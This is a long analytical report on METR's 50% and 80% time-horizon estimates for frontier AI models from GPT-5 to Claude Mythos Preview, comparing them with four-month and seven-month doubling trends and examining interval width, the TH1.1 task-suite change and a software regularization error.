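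Transformer, a weekly newsletter on AI, described the general response to GPT-5 as underwhelming. François Fleuret, a researcher at Meta, called the release a sign of a plateau, and the AI critic Gary Marcus saw diminishing returns. On METR's measure, however, progress had neither stopped nor slowed, as GPT-5 beat the old trend by nearly four months. Expectations were high partly because of the model's name. According to Rohan Pandey, who worked on GPT-5, OpenAI had pretrained each major GPT model from GPT-2 to GPT-4 with about a hundred times more computing power than the one before. (Pretraining is the first and traditionally largest stage of training, on huge amounts of text.) GPT-5 had no such increase, so it is a poor test of what a much larger model could do. It is still a fair test of the trend line, which predicts the best available time horizon however companies achieve it.

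### The 80% horizon

GPT-5 looked less impressive at an 80% success rate. METR put its horizon at about 25 minutes, with an interval of 8 to 65 minutes. o3 and Claude Opus 4 had shared the previous best of about 20 minutes. METR's later estimates on TH1 are 26 and 27 minutes.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon on TH1 was 15 minutes. Starting from there, the seven-month line predicts 26 minutes at GPT-5's release date, and the four-month line predicts 38. GPT-5's 80% horizon is on the seven-month line and about half a doubling below the four-month line. Its 50% horizon is on the four-month line and half a doubling above the seven-month line.

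The two results differ because GPT-5's success rate falls more gradually than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's as tasks get longer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon was 3.7 times its 80% horizon, while GPT-5's was about five times its 80% horizon. GPT-5 gained more on long tasks, which it solves some of the time, than in reliability on shorter ones. The gap was wider for Grok 4. Its 50% horizon of 109 minutes was a record, but its 80% horizon was 15 minutes, no better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's five months earlier, so it would not count as a frontier model on the 80% measure.

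GPT-5's 80% figure is weak evidence on its own because its interval is three doublings wide. The 80% horizon depends on the slope of the fitted curve as well as its position, so a few faulty short tasks can change it a lot. METR finds that the 50% and 80% trends are very similar over the long run. The 80% result is still a reason for caution about the faster rate, at least for uses where an agent has to be reliable.

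### A faster year or a single jump

Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, estimates that the doubling time was around 135 days in 2025, 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.) By this measure, progress in 2025 was about 50% faster than the historical rate.

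A rough check that compares record-holding models gives similar doubling times. The horizon grew from 8.5 minutes for GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023 to 41 minutes for o1, the last record-holder of 2024. That took 395 days, or 174 days per doubling. It then reached 138 minutes with GPT-5 245 days later, or 140 days per doubling.

The 2024 figure differs from METR's estimated doubling times for models released that year, which were between 104 and 143 days, because the two counts start at different points. METR's subset begins with GPT-4o in May 2024, whose time horizon of 9.2 minutes was hardly better than GPT-4 Turbo's half a year earlier. It therefore leaves out the flat period between those models and keeps the rapid growth that followed, while counting from the end of 2023 includes both. Neither choice is wrong, but a doubling time for a single year depends heavily on one or two models near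 its start or end.

Greenblatt notes that the 2025 data are also consistent with a single jump at o3, followed by progress closer to the historical rate. The measured horizons fit that description well. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to o3, the horizon grew at a rate of one doubling every 68 days. From o3 to GPT-5, it grew by 0.55 doublings in 113 days, or one doubling every 204 days.

Starting from o3's 94 minutes, the two accounts make different predictions for GPT-5:

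- If the seven-month rate resumed after o3, GPT-5 should have had 94 × 2^(113/213) ≈ 136 minutes.
- If the horizon kept doubling every four months, it should have had 94 × 2^(113/122) ≈ 179 minutes.

METR measured a time horizon of 138 minutes for GPT-5, released in August. That was 0.5 doublings above the trend line with a seven-month doubling time, the same gap as for o3 in April. Against the line with a four-month doubling time, the gap shrank from 0.3 doublings for o3 to zero for GPT-5.

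This is the best evidence from mid-2025 against a lasting speed-up, but it depends on using o3 as the starting point, and o3 is the model whose horizon METR has found hardest to measure precisely. Its estimates range from 78 to 121 minutes across METR's combinations of tasks and software, a proportionally wider gap than the one between 136 and 179. METR's later task suite also weakened the case for a single jump, because it raised GPT-5's horizon much more than o3's.

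Greenblatt took a single jump seriously because companies had greatly scaled up reinforcement learning, and several had finished training runs much larger than GPT-4's, yet no very large leap in horizons had followed. Greenblatt had thought an eight-hour horizon possible by then in a very fast year, but it was still 1.8 doublings away. Adding more reinforcement learning to the same pretrained model may also bring smaller gains each time. Greenblatt guessed that horizons would double about every 170 days over the next two years, a rate between the two lines.

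One reader of the essay objected that this was a lot to conclude from a single release. The reader suggested that OpenAI might have built GPT-5 to be cheap to run while continuing to work on stronger models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did say that the main aim had been usefulness and affordability. If the reader was right, GPT-5 understated what OpenAI could do in August 2025. The published trend has the same limitation, because METR also built it from released models.

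## Claude Opus 4.5 and its very wide interval

From April to mid-November 2025, every new record on TH1 was between a third and a half of a doubling above the seven-month line. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November, and METR estimated its 50% time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, more than a doubling above the seven-month line and slightly above the four-month line. The confidence interval was far wider than usual, from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

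### The other autumn models

Shortly before Opus 4.5 came out, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September, and OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model specialised for programming, on 19 November. The table uses the TH1 figures that METR gave in January 2026, so the Opus 4.5 interval differs slightly from the one METR first published.

| Model | Released (2025) | 50% time horizon in minutes (95% interval) | Gap to seven-month line | Gap to four-month line | Record? |
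|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September | 122 (59–252) | +0.1 | −0.7 | No |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November | 173 (81–411) | +0.4 | −0.6 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November | 289 (110–1,268) | +1.1 | +0.1 | Yes |

Sonnet 4.5 fell 16 minutes short of GPT-5's record, which GPT-5.1-Codex-Max then beat by 35 minutes. When GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was released, METR had estimated its horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval of 75 to 350 minutes, and called it a low-risk, on-trend improvement.

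Before Opus 4.5, the results fit the idea that progress had jumped once, at o3, and then returned to its old pace. Starting from o3's 94 minutes, a seven-month doubling time predicts 190 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's release date, and a four-month doubling time predicts 323. Its measured time horizon was 173 minutes, close to the first prediction and far below the second. Opus 4.5 came out five days later, when the two predictions were 194 and 332 minutes, and its 289 minutes was much closer to the second.

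### Scoring Opus 4.5

METR published the Opus 4.5 estimate on 19 December, but the score depends on the release date, 273 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

- The seven-month line predicts 56 × 2^(273/213) ≈ 136 minutes, or 2 hours 16 minutes. The gap is log₂(289/136) ≈ +1.1.
- The four-month line predicts 56 × 2^(273/122) ≈ 264 minutes, or 4 hours 24 minutes. The gap is log₂(289/264) ≈ +0.1.

The seven-month line doesn't reach 289 minutes until mid-July 2026, so Opus 4.5 was about seven and a half months ahead of that trend but on time by the faster one. David Rein, a METR researcher and co-author of the original paper, had reached a similar figure two months before the release. In a late-September interview with Daniel Filan, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, he calculated that a four-month doubling time would put models at four hours by the end of the year.

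Both predictions are inside the interval, so by the loosest standard Opus 4.5 is consistent with either line. But 136 minutes is near the bottom of the interval. If the lower half of METR's resampled estimates follows a bell curve on a log scale, only about one in fifteen falls below 136 minutes. The same rough calculation for GPT-5 and its seven-month prediction gives about one in seven. So Opus 4.5 is better evidence against the slower line than GPT-5 was, even though its interval is much wider, because most of the extra width is on the upper side. (This treats Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56 minutes as exact, which it isn't.)

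### The 80% horizon fell

Opus 4.5's 80% time horizon was 27 minutes, below the previous best of 32 minutes, set by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 15 minutes, a trend that doubles every seven months reaches 36 minutes by Opus 4.5's release date, and one that doubles every four months reaches 71. Opus 4.5 was 0.4 doublings below the slower trend at 80%, although it was 1.1 doublings above that trend at 50%.

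Opus 4.5's fitted curve is unusually flat. Its 50% horizon is 10.7 times its 80% horizon, while a ratio of about five is normal. Its ratio implies a slope *β* of about 0.4, compared with about 0.6 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so each doubling of task length multiplies Opus 4.5's odds of failure by only 1.5.

The fall in the 80% horizon from 32 minutes to 27 doesn't necessarily mean that Opus 4.5 was less reliable on half-hour tasks. Thomas Kwa, a lead author on the original paper, explained why in a note METR (2026) published in January. The fitted curve has only two parameters, so it can't match the high and low success rates separately. Better performance on tasks far beyond a model's 50% horizon flattens the curve, which can shorten the 80% horizon.

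The same thing happens in reverse with very short tasks. A logistic curve gives a strong model a near-certain chance of solving a task that takes people a few seconds, so a single odd failure there counts heavily and flattens the whole fitted curve. An analysis that METR (2026) published in March tested this on Opus 4.5's successor, Claude Opus 4.6, by changing every failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. Although this improved the model's results, its 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled. If Opus 4.5's flat curve has a similar cause, its 50% horizon is somewhat too long and its 80% horizon too short.

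A mistake in METR's software at the time also raised the estimate: a penalty made every curve slightly too flat. When METR removed the penalty in March 2026, recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20%. A 20% cut would leave Opus 4.5 at 231 minutes, still about three-quarters of a doubling above the seven-month line.

### Why the upper end is so far out

The upper bound of 20 hours 25 minutes is more than four times the estimate, while the estimate is 2.7 times the lower bound.

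First, TH1 had few long tasks. Only 14 of its 170 tasks took people eight hours or more, and none took longer than 30 hours. Seven of the 14 were the RE-Bench tasks. In its *Progress Report* (2025) for September to November, METR warned that frontier models could already complete many of the tasks used to measure the time horizon, and said it was building longer ones.

Second, a flat curve turns small changes in success rate into large changes in horizon. Raising a model's success rate at its 50% horizon from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the log-odds, which lengthens the horizon by 0.41/*β* doublings. That is 0.7 doublings for a slope of 0.6 and a whole doubling for Opus 4.5's slope of 0.4, so ten percentage points would turn a five-hour horizon into a ten-hour one.

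Third, METR's resampling draws tasks at random with repeats allowed, so some samples leave out several of the long tasks that the model failed. These failures bring the curve down. Without enough of them, the curve is still above one half at the longest tasks, and the point where it crosses one half is an extrapolation beyond them.

A hypothetical agent shows how lopsided the result can be. Suppose a suite has many 30-minute tasks, of which the agent solves 80%, and 14 eight-hour tasks, of which it solves six. The log-odds fall from 1.39 to ln(6/8) = −0.29 over the four doublings from 30 minutes to eight hours, so *β* = 0.42, and the curve crosses 50% at 298 minutes. Opus 4.5 has similar horizons, about five hours at 50% and half an hour at 80%.

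When only the 14 long tasks are resampled, the number of solved tasks varies from sample to sample, and each number gives a different horizon.

| Solved tasks among the 14 drawn | Share of samples | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6% | 2.1 hours |
| 4 | 13% | 2.7 hours |
| 5 | 19% | 3.5 hours |
| 6 (as in the real suite) | 21% | 5.0 hours |
| 7 | 18% | 8.0 hours |
| 8 | 12% | 16.5 hours |
| 9 | 6% | 62 hours |

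Samples with two too few solved tasks are about as common as samples with two too many, but having two too few roughly halves the horizon, from 5.0 hours to 2.7, while having two too many more than triples it. About 2% of samples have ten solved tasks, which gives a horizon of over a thousand hours, although the agent attempted no tasks longer than eight hours.

The toy suite exaggerates the effect because all its long tasks have the same length and none of its tasks fall between 30 minutes and eight hours. METR's real tasks are more spread out in length, so its upper bound stopped at around 20 hours. That bound is still a poor guide to what the model could do. The Decoder's article *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported METR's view that the upper limit was probably noise from limited test data. METR also said it would be surprised if Opus 4.5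 had a horizon above 20 hours.

Random variation between runs seems to explain little of the interval's width. METR later ran Opus 4.5 on the same 170 tasks with different software and got 270 minutes instead of 289, with an interval almost as wide, from 106 to 1,258 minutes. The interval mostly reflects how the estimate might change with a different set of tasks. Adding long tasks therefore narrows it more than extra runs do. When METR added some in January 2026, the upper bound fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

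### What the interval leaves out

METR's resampling treats the human time for every task as exact, but for long tasks it often isn't. METR had timed people successfully on only six of the 14 longest tasks in TH1, and researchers estimated the times for the rest. One of METR's harder tasks is to find two inputs that give the same output from a modified version of MD5, an old algorithm that turns any file into a short fingerprint. Rein told Filan that, as far as he remembered, METR had no timed human attempt at it. People who could do such tasks are harder to find, cost more and fail more often.

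METR's March analysis found that 80% of single human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. Because of these errors, the tasks that look longest are more likely to be overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a forum reanalysis of METR's data, included the uncertainty in human times and found that the intervals grew by 14%. That is small compared with Opus 4.5's interval, which already spans a factor of eleven. A systematic error in the lengths of the long tasks would matter more because it would shift the estimate itself.

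### Why a comparison between models is firmer

The interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max runs up to 411 minutes and the one for Opus 4.5 starts at 110. Despite this large overlap, it may still be possible to say which model was better, because METR fits and resamples each model separately, and the largest source of error, the choice of tasks, is the same for both.

The agent in the made-up suite, A, can be compared with a second agent, B, which solves the same share of 30-minute tasks but only four of the 14 long ones, all of which A also solves. B's horizon is 2.7 hours, with a resampled interval of about 1.3 to 8 hours. A's interval starts at 2.1 hours, so the two intervals overlap widely. But when both agents are scored on the same random sample of tasks, A never does worse than B, because A solves every task that B solves. A's horizon is longer in 88% of samples and equal in the other 12%, which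 contain neither of the two long tasks that only A solves.

Real models don't nest this neatly, but they do tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between the models they tested. The published intervals don't show how strongly the errors in two horizon estimates are correlated, so any probability that Opus 4.5 had a longer horizon than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is a guess. The intervals would imply a chance of roughly 75% if the errors were independent and about 87% if their correlation were 0.7.

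The most important comparison for the trend is with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where both lines start. Opus 4.5's horizon was 5.2 times as long after 273 days, or a doubling every 115 days. The seven-month rate predicts a ratio of 2.4 and the four-month rate a ratio of 4.7. The shared error cancels less well here because the two horizons depend on different tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's depends mainly on tasks of around an hour, and also on slightly longer ones. *How to game the METR plot* notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved almost 60% of the tasks between one and two hours, but its horizon came out at 59 minutes because it solved none of those between two and four hours. Opus 4.5's horizon depends mostly on much longer tasks, many of which have no human times.

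Kwa's note credits a METR colleague, Tom Cunningham, with noticing that METR could misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025 if its estimates for the long tasks are systematically too high or too low. The error would affect the strong models of late 2025 and barely affect the early ones, so comparing a late model with an early one wouldn't remove it.

### How METR's researchers read the figure

Kwa wrote the January note partly because people kept overstating how precise the measurements were. Kwa quoted the Opus 4.5 figure with its interval, added that "we mean those error bars", and had no idea whether the true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Both values are above the seven-month line, by 0.6 and 1.5 doublings. The lower value is a third of a doubling below the four-month line, and the higher one is just over half a doubling above it. On Kwa's reading, Opus 4.5 was ahead of the old trend,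 but nobody could tell whether it was ahead of the newer one.

Kwa also thought it made little sense to care whether a model was just below the frontier or 10% or 20% above the previous best. People who read the chart as a leaderboard focus on such differences. Opus 4.5's 67% lead over GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is large enough to discuss, but GPT-5.1-Codex-Max led GPT-5 by only 25%.

Opus 4.5's time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes refers to how long tasks take humans, as Rein and Kwa both pointed out. The most common misreading is that the model can work on its own for that long. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) recommended an MIT Technology Review article for its account of this and other misunderstandings.

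A model with that horizon still often fails on shorter tasks, although other readers concluded that they could hand over any job under five hours. Opus 4.5's horizon at an 80% success rate is only 27 minutes. According to Kwa, some work is only worth automating at a success rate of 98% or more, because mistakes are costly or hard to notice. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the amount of work that people can delegate, because a model that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure will take a person longer to fix.

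The tasks don't cover most kinds of work either. METR compares the human times to those of a new hire or a freelancer with no background on the project, so a five-hour task on this scale might take an experienced member of the team much less time. Time horizons outside software can be very different. For example, Kwa put Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

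## The January 2026 change of test suite

Opus 4.5's interval was wide mainly because TH1 had few long tasks. On 29 January 2026 METR replaced that suite with a larger one, Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1), and measured 14 models again. Horizons fell for the GPT-4 models of 2023 and rose for recent models, so growth since 2023 looked faster. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days. GPT-5 moved from the four-month line to half a doubling above it, while Opus 4.5's position hardly changed.

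### What METR changed

METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, which took the suite from 170 tasks to 228. All the new tasks come from HCAST and passed METR's quality checks only after the original paper. HCAST has 189 tasks, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). TH1.1 uses 157 of them, up from 97. It still has 66 few-second tasks, and it has five RE-Bench problems instead of seven.

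Of the 53 updates, 27 changed a task's definition, 13 changed its human time and 13 changed both. METR generally rewrote or removed tasks that had confusing instructions or faulty scoring, or were easy to cheat on. These repairs should help strong models more than weak ones, because a weak model fails a hard task whether or not the scoring works. GPT-5's horizon rose by 28% when METR removed seven faulty tasks from TH1 in November 2025, so repairs may explain a good part of its rise on TH1.1.

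The number of tasks rated at eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. Only five of the 31 have human times from timed attempts, and researchers estimated the other 26. Across the whole suite, 29% of human times are now estimates, compared with about 12% in March 2025, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. METR's Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the estimated human times as one reason that time-horizon estimates for the latest models were noisier than in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, asks whether agents become more likely to fail as a task goes on, and on TH1.1 the answer depends on how METR obtained the human times.

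METR switched its evaluation software from Vivaria to Inspect at the same time. On the old tasks, the switch alone cut GPT-4o's horizon from 9.2 minutes to 6.0. On the new tasks, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 had nearly the same horizons with either software. Models scored higher on Vivaria in 51 tasks and higher on Inspect in 31, but only three differences were statistically significant. METR concludes that the software explains a relatively small share of the revisions and that the rest come from the tasks and from chance.

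### The revised estimates

All horizons in the table are 50% time horizons in minutes, with 95% intervals.

| Model | TH1 | TH1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) | +18% |
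| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

METR notes that the new estimates generally lie within the old intervals. However, GPT-4 Turbo's new estimate of 3.6 minutes is below its old lower bound of 4.0. On TH1 it was well ahead of the GPT-4 released eight months earlier, but on TH1.1 the two are level.

METR doesn't say which tasks lowered the GPT-4 models' horizons. The software can't explain the drop for the March 2023 version, because METR ran the new tasks on Vivaria before that model was retired. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* finds that tasks taking people 2 minutes and tasks taking 30 are almost equally hard for AI, so a small change in success rate can shift a horizon of a few minutes a lot.

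The long tasks added to the suite narrowed Opus 4.5's confidence interval but not GPT-5's, whose upper bound is about 4.1 times its lower bound on both suites. In its March 2026 analysis, METR tested how much errors in the human completion times for the longest tasks might matter by counting every task longer than eight hours as eight hours. This cut recent models' 50% horizons by 10–15%.

### Why the line since 2023 got steeper

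METR fitted the trend over three periods on each suite.

| Models released from | Doubling time on TH1 (days) | Doubling time on TH1.1 (days) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 (162–223) | 196 |
| 2023 | 165 (129–211) | 131 (107–161) |
| 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The change from TH1 to TH1.1 lowered GPT-4's estimated horizon and raised Opus 4.5's, which makes the trend between them steeper. Opus 4.5 came out 986 days after GPT-4. Over that period, the horizon grew from 5.4 to 289 minutes on TH1 (5.7 doublings, or one every 172 days) and from 3.5 to 320 minutes on TH1.1 (6.5 doublings, or one every 151 days). The doubling time of METR's fitted line fell from 165 days to 131, which METR describes as 20% faster progress. Measured in doublings per year, the rate rose 26%, from 2.2 to 2.8.

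METR also changed the list of models, re-running only 14 of the 33 it had measured on TH1. Of the rest, some were no longer publicly available, and others were so far behind the frontier that they were unlikely to affect the trend. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the software that runs them.

Leaving out weak models does not affect the trend, because only record-holders count towards it. But Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max were also left out, and all three had held the record on TH1. They were below the four-month line on TH1, so dropping them could have made recent growth look faster than it was. In a least-squares fit to the TH1 horizons, the doubling time is 165 days with all 14 record-holders since GPT-4, the same as METR's figure, and 164 days without those three. The selection of models therefore explains almost none of the drop to 131 days.

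The same fit shows where the drop came from. Each row uses the 11 remaining models, with some of their TH1 horizons replaced by TH1.1 horizons.

| Horizons replaced | Doubling time (days) |
|---|---|
| None | 164 |
| The two GPT-4 models of 2023 | 142 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 | 153 |
| All six, and GPT-4o | 131 |

The last row matches METR's TH1.1 figure even though it keeps the TH1 horizons of the other four models, all released in 2024. More than half of the steepening comes from the two GPT-4 models, which OpenAI released over a year before METR published its trend.

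The doubling times since 2024 are harder to interpret because METR gives no intervals for them. A plain fit to the TH1 record-holders from GPT-4o onwards also gives about 131 days, compared with METR's 109. METR may have used a different set of models.

The 196-day figure barely changed, partly because METR kept the TH1 horizons of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 in both fits. The 11% rise in Opus 4.5's horizon also adds only 0.15 of a doubling to the roughly 13 between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5. However, METR reports that the new fit is slightly less linear. When GPT-4's horizon drops to 3.5 minutes, the doubling time between GPT-2 and GPT-4 lengthens from 210 days to 231, while the doubling time after GPT-4 shortens.

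In its original March 2025 paper, METR reported that time horizons grew in 2023–2025 at a rate within 11% of the 2019–2025 rate. The results on TH1.1 weaken that finding, because they show growth since 2023 about 50% faster than the long-run rate.

### GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 scored again

On TH1.1, both lines start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's new horizon of 60 minutes. For GPT-5, released 164 days later, the seven-month line gives 60 × 2^(164/213) ≈ 102 minutes. GPT-5's measured horizon is 214 minutes, which is log₂(214/102) ≈ 1.1 doublings above the line.

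| Model | Suite | Measured (minutes) | Seven-month prediction | Gap | Four-month prediction | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | TH1 | 138 | 95 | +0.5 | 142 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5 | TH1.1 | 214 | 102 | +1.1 | 152 | +0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | TH1 | 289 | 136 | +1.1 | 264 | +0.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | TH1.1 | 320 | 146 | +1.1 | 283 | +0.2 |

GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are above the seven-month line on both suites. The line's predictions were inside both models' intervals on TH1 but are below them on TH1.1, where GPT-5's interval starts at 117 minutes and Opus 4.5's at 170. This evidence against the line depends heavily on the 60-minute estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose interval extends to 106 minutes. If that model's true horizon were 70 minutes, both predictions would be inside the intervals again.

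METR's January figures are also affected by the software mistake that it corrected in March, which had inflated recent models' horizons by up to a quarter. If the correction lowered the estimates and intervals for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 by the full 20%, the intervals would start at 94 and 136 minutes respectively and would again contain the seven-month predictions. GPT-5 would be 0.7 doublings above the seven-month line and Opus 4.5 would be 0.8 above.

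The new suite also changed the apparent timing of progress during 2025. On TH1, the horizon doubled every 204 days from o3 to GPT-5 and every 102 days from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5. On TH1.1, growth slowed instead, from a doubling every 137 days to one every 188 days. The case for a single jump at o3 relied on the slow growth from o3 to GPT-5, most of which disappears on TH1.1. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, though, the two suites give nearly the same doubling time, 115 days on TH1 and 113 on TH1.1.

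### Changing the tasks after the forecast

An out-of-sample test assumes that the forecast and the later measurements use the same scale. METR published its trend with one set of tasks and adopted another ten months later, after seeing how 2025 models performed. It had no fixed rule for choosing tasks, so another reasonable selection could have given a different slope, though nothing suggests that METR chose tasks to make the trend steeper.

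Starting the lines from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's re-measured horizon corrects for a suite that lengthens every model's horizon by the same proportion, but not for one that spreads models further apart. From GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizon doubled every 211 days on TH1 and every 174 days on TH1.1. Using 174 days as the old pace raises the predictions to 115 minutes for GPT-5 and 178 minutes for Opus 4.5, and shrinks the gaps from +1.1 doublings for each model to +0.9 for GPT-5 and +0.8 for Opus 4.5. The old pace still underpredicts both models, but about a quarter of a doubling of each model's lead comes from the change of tasks.

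The speed-up after February 2025 is smaller on the new suite, even though the trend since 2023 is steeper there. The doubling time fell from 211 days before Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 115 after it on TH1, and from 174 to 113 on TH1.1. On TH1.1, more of the acceleration came before METR made its forecast.

According to METR, the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty and so show a slightly different trend. METR considers this a natural result of updating the tasks without rigid selection criteria, and thinks the new suite is enough of an improvement overall to justify slightly changing what it measures. A week before the release, METR had warned that its task distribution was not very well defined, and that reasonable ways of extending it to much longer tasks could produce quite different trends.

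METR points out that the new doubling time since 2023, 131 days, is just inside the old interval, which starts at 129. The old figure of 165 days is outside the new interval, which ends at 161. METR also acknowledges that these intervals describe how much the result would vary with an entirely new set of tasks, while the two suites overlap heavily. About two-thirds of the tasks in TH1.1 were already in TH1, 102 of them unchanged, so a drop of 34 days is more surprising than it would be between two unrelated suites. That supports METR's view that the new tasks differ in kind.

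Running later models on both suites could show how the change affected their horizons, but for models released after November 2025, METR published horizons only on the new scale, not on TH1.

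## Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview at the top of the test's range

On 20 February 2026, three weeks after releasing its larger suite, TH1.1, METR estimated the 50% time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 14.5 hours, close to the suite's limit. It cut the estimate to 12 hours on 3 March after finding a mistake in its software. In May it estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which set the next record, had a horizon of 16 hours or more, and warned that the suite could not reliably measure horizons that long. Both models are about two doublings above the seven-month trend line. OpenAI and Google models from the same months have horizons of about six hours, roughly one doubling above the line.

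### The models of early 2026

The table lists the models that METR measured on TH1.1 between February and May 2026. Both lines start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon | Gap to seven-month line | Gap to four-month line | Record at 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 3.7 hours | 43 minutes | +0.6 | −0.3 | Yes |
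| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 55 minutes | +1.2 | +0.2 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 12 hours (5–66) | 70 minutes | +2.0 | +0.7 | Yes |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 5.8 hours | 47 minutes | +0.9 | −0.3 | No |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | +1.0 | −0.3 | No |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | +0.8 | −0.6 | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 7 April 2026 | at least 16 hours (8.5–55) | 186 minutes | at least +2.1 | at least +0.7 | Yes |

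The 50% figures include the March correction. The 80% figures for Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex date from February, so they are probably a few minutes too low. The usual interval runs from about half the estimate to about double it, which would put GPT-5.2's 5.9 hours between three and twelve hours.

Gemini 3 Pro held the record for only six days, until Claude Opus 4.5 came out. GPT-5.2 then led Opus 4.5 by an hour.

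### Opus 4.6 before and after the correction

The February estimate for Opus 4.6 had an interval of 6 to 98 hours. Aigazine, a news site, reported that the estimate was the highest METR had published. METR described its test suite as "nearly saturated" in its progress report for that winter.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the corrected interval as 5 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.7 doublings, more than Opus 4.5's did before METR added long tasks in January. Joel Becker, a METR researcher, told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the February figure to something like 8 or 20 hours.

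### What the mistake did to the curve

Regularization is a common statistical technique that adds a penalty for extreme parameter values, which keeps a small dataset from producing a wild fit. METR meant to choose the horizon *h* and slope *β* that make an agent's results most probable. Until March its software instead maximised, for each agent,

$$C\,\ell(h,\beta) - \beta^2, \qquad C = 10,$$

where *ℓ* is the weighted log-likelihood, a measure of how well the curve fits the results. The penalty *β*² is larger for steeper curves, so the software always chose a slightly flatter curve than the data called for. METR fixed this by raising *C* to 100,000, which leaves the penalty with no practical effect.

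Flattening a curve does not move all of it in one direction. The fit still has to match the overall share of tasks the agent solves, so the curve tilts around a point in the middle of the data. For Opus 4.6, the published horizons are enough to reconstruct the tilt:

- With the penalty, the 50% horizon was 14.5 hours and the 80% horizon 63 minutes, which gives *β* = 0.37.
- Without it, the horizons were 12 hours and 70 minutes, which gives *β* = 0.41.
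- The two curves cross at about 2.7 hours, where both give a 71% chance of success.

The penalised curve is too high for tasks longer than 2.7 hours and too low for shorter ones. At 12 hours the difference is only two and a half percentage points, but the curve is so flat there that this moved the 50% horizon by two and a half hours.

The penalty distorts a model's horizon more the further that horizon is from its crossing point. It lengthened the horizons of strong models, which are far above that point because the suite has few long tasks, and shortened those of weak models, which are below it. Horizons in between hardly moved. The correction cut Gemini 3 Pro's horizon by about 6%, Opus 4.5's by 8%, GPT-5.2's by 10% and Opus 4.6's by 17%. The mistake had made growth look slightly too fast because it shortened the horizons of early models and lengthened those of late ones. Correcting it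 changes the comparison with the old trend little, with Opus 4.5's lead over the seven-month line shrinking from 1.1 doublings to 1.0.

### Scoring Opus 4.6

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, 346 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

- The seven-month line predicts 60 × 2^(346/213) ≈ 185 minutes, or 3.1 hours. The gap is log₂(12/3.1) ≈ +2.0.
- The four-month line predicts 60 × 2^(346/122) ≈ 428 minutes, or 7.1 hours. The gap is log₂(12/7.1) ≈ +0.7.

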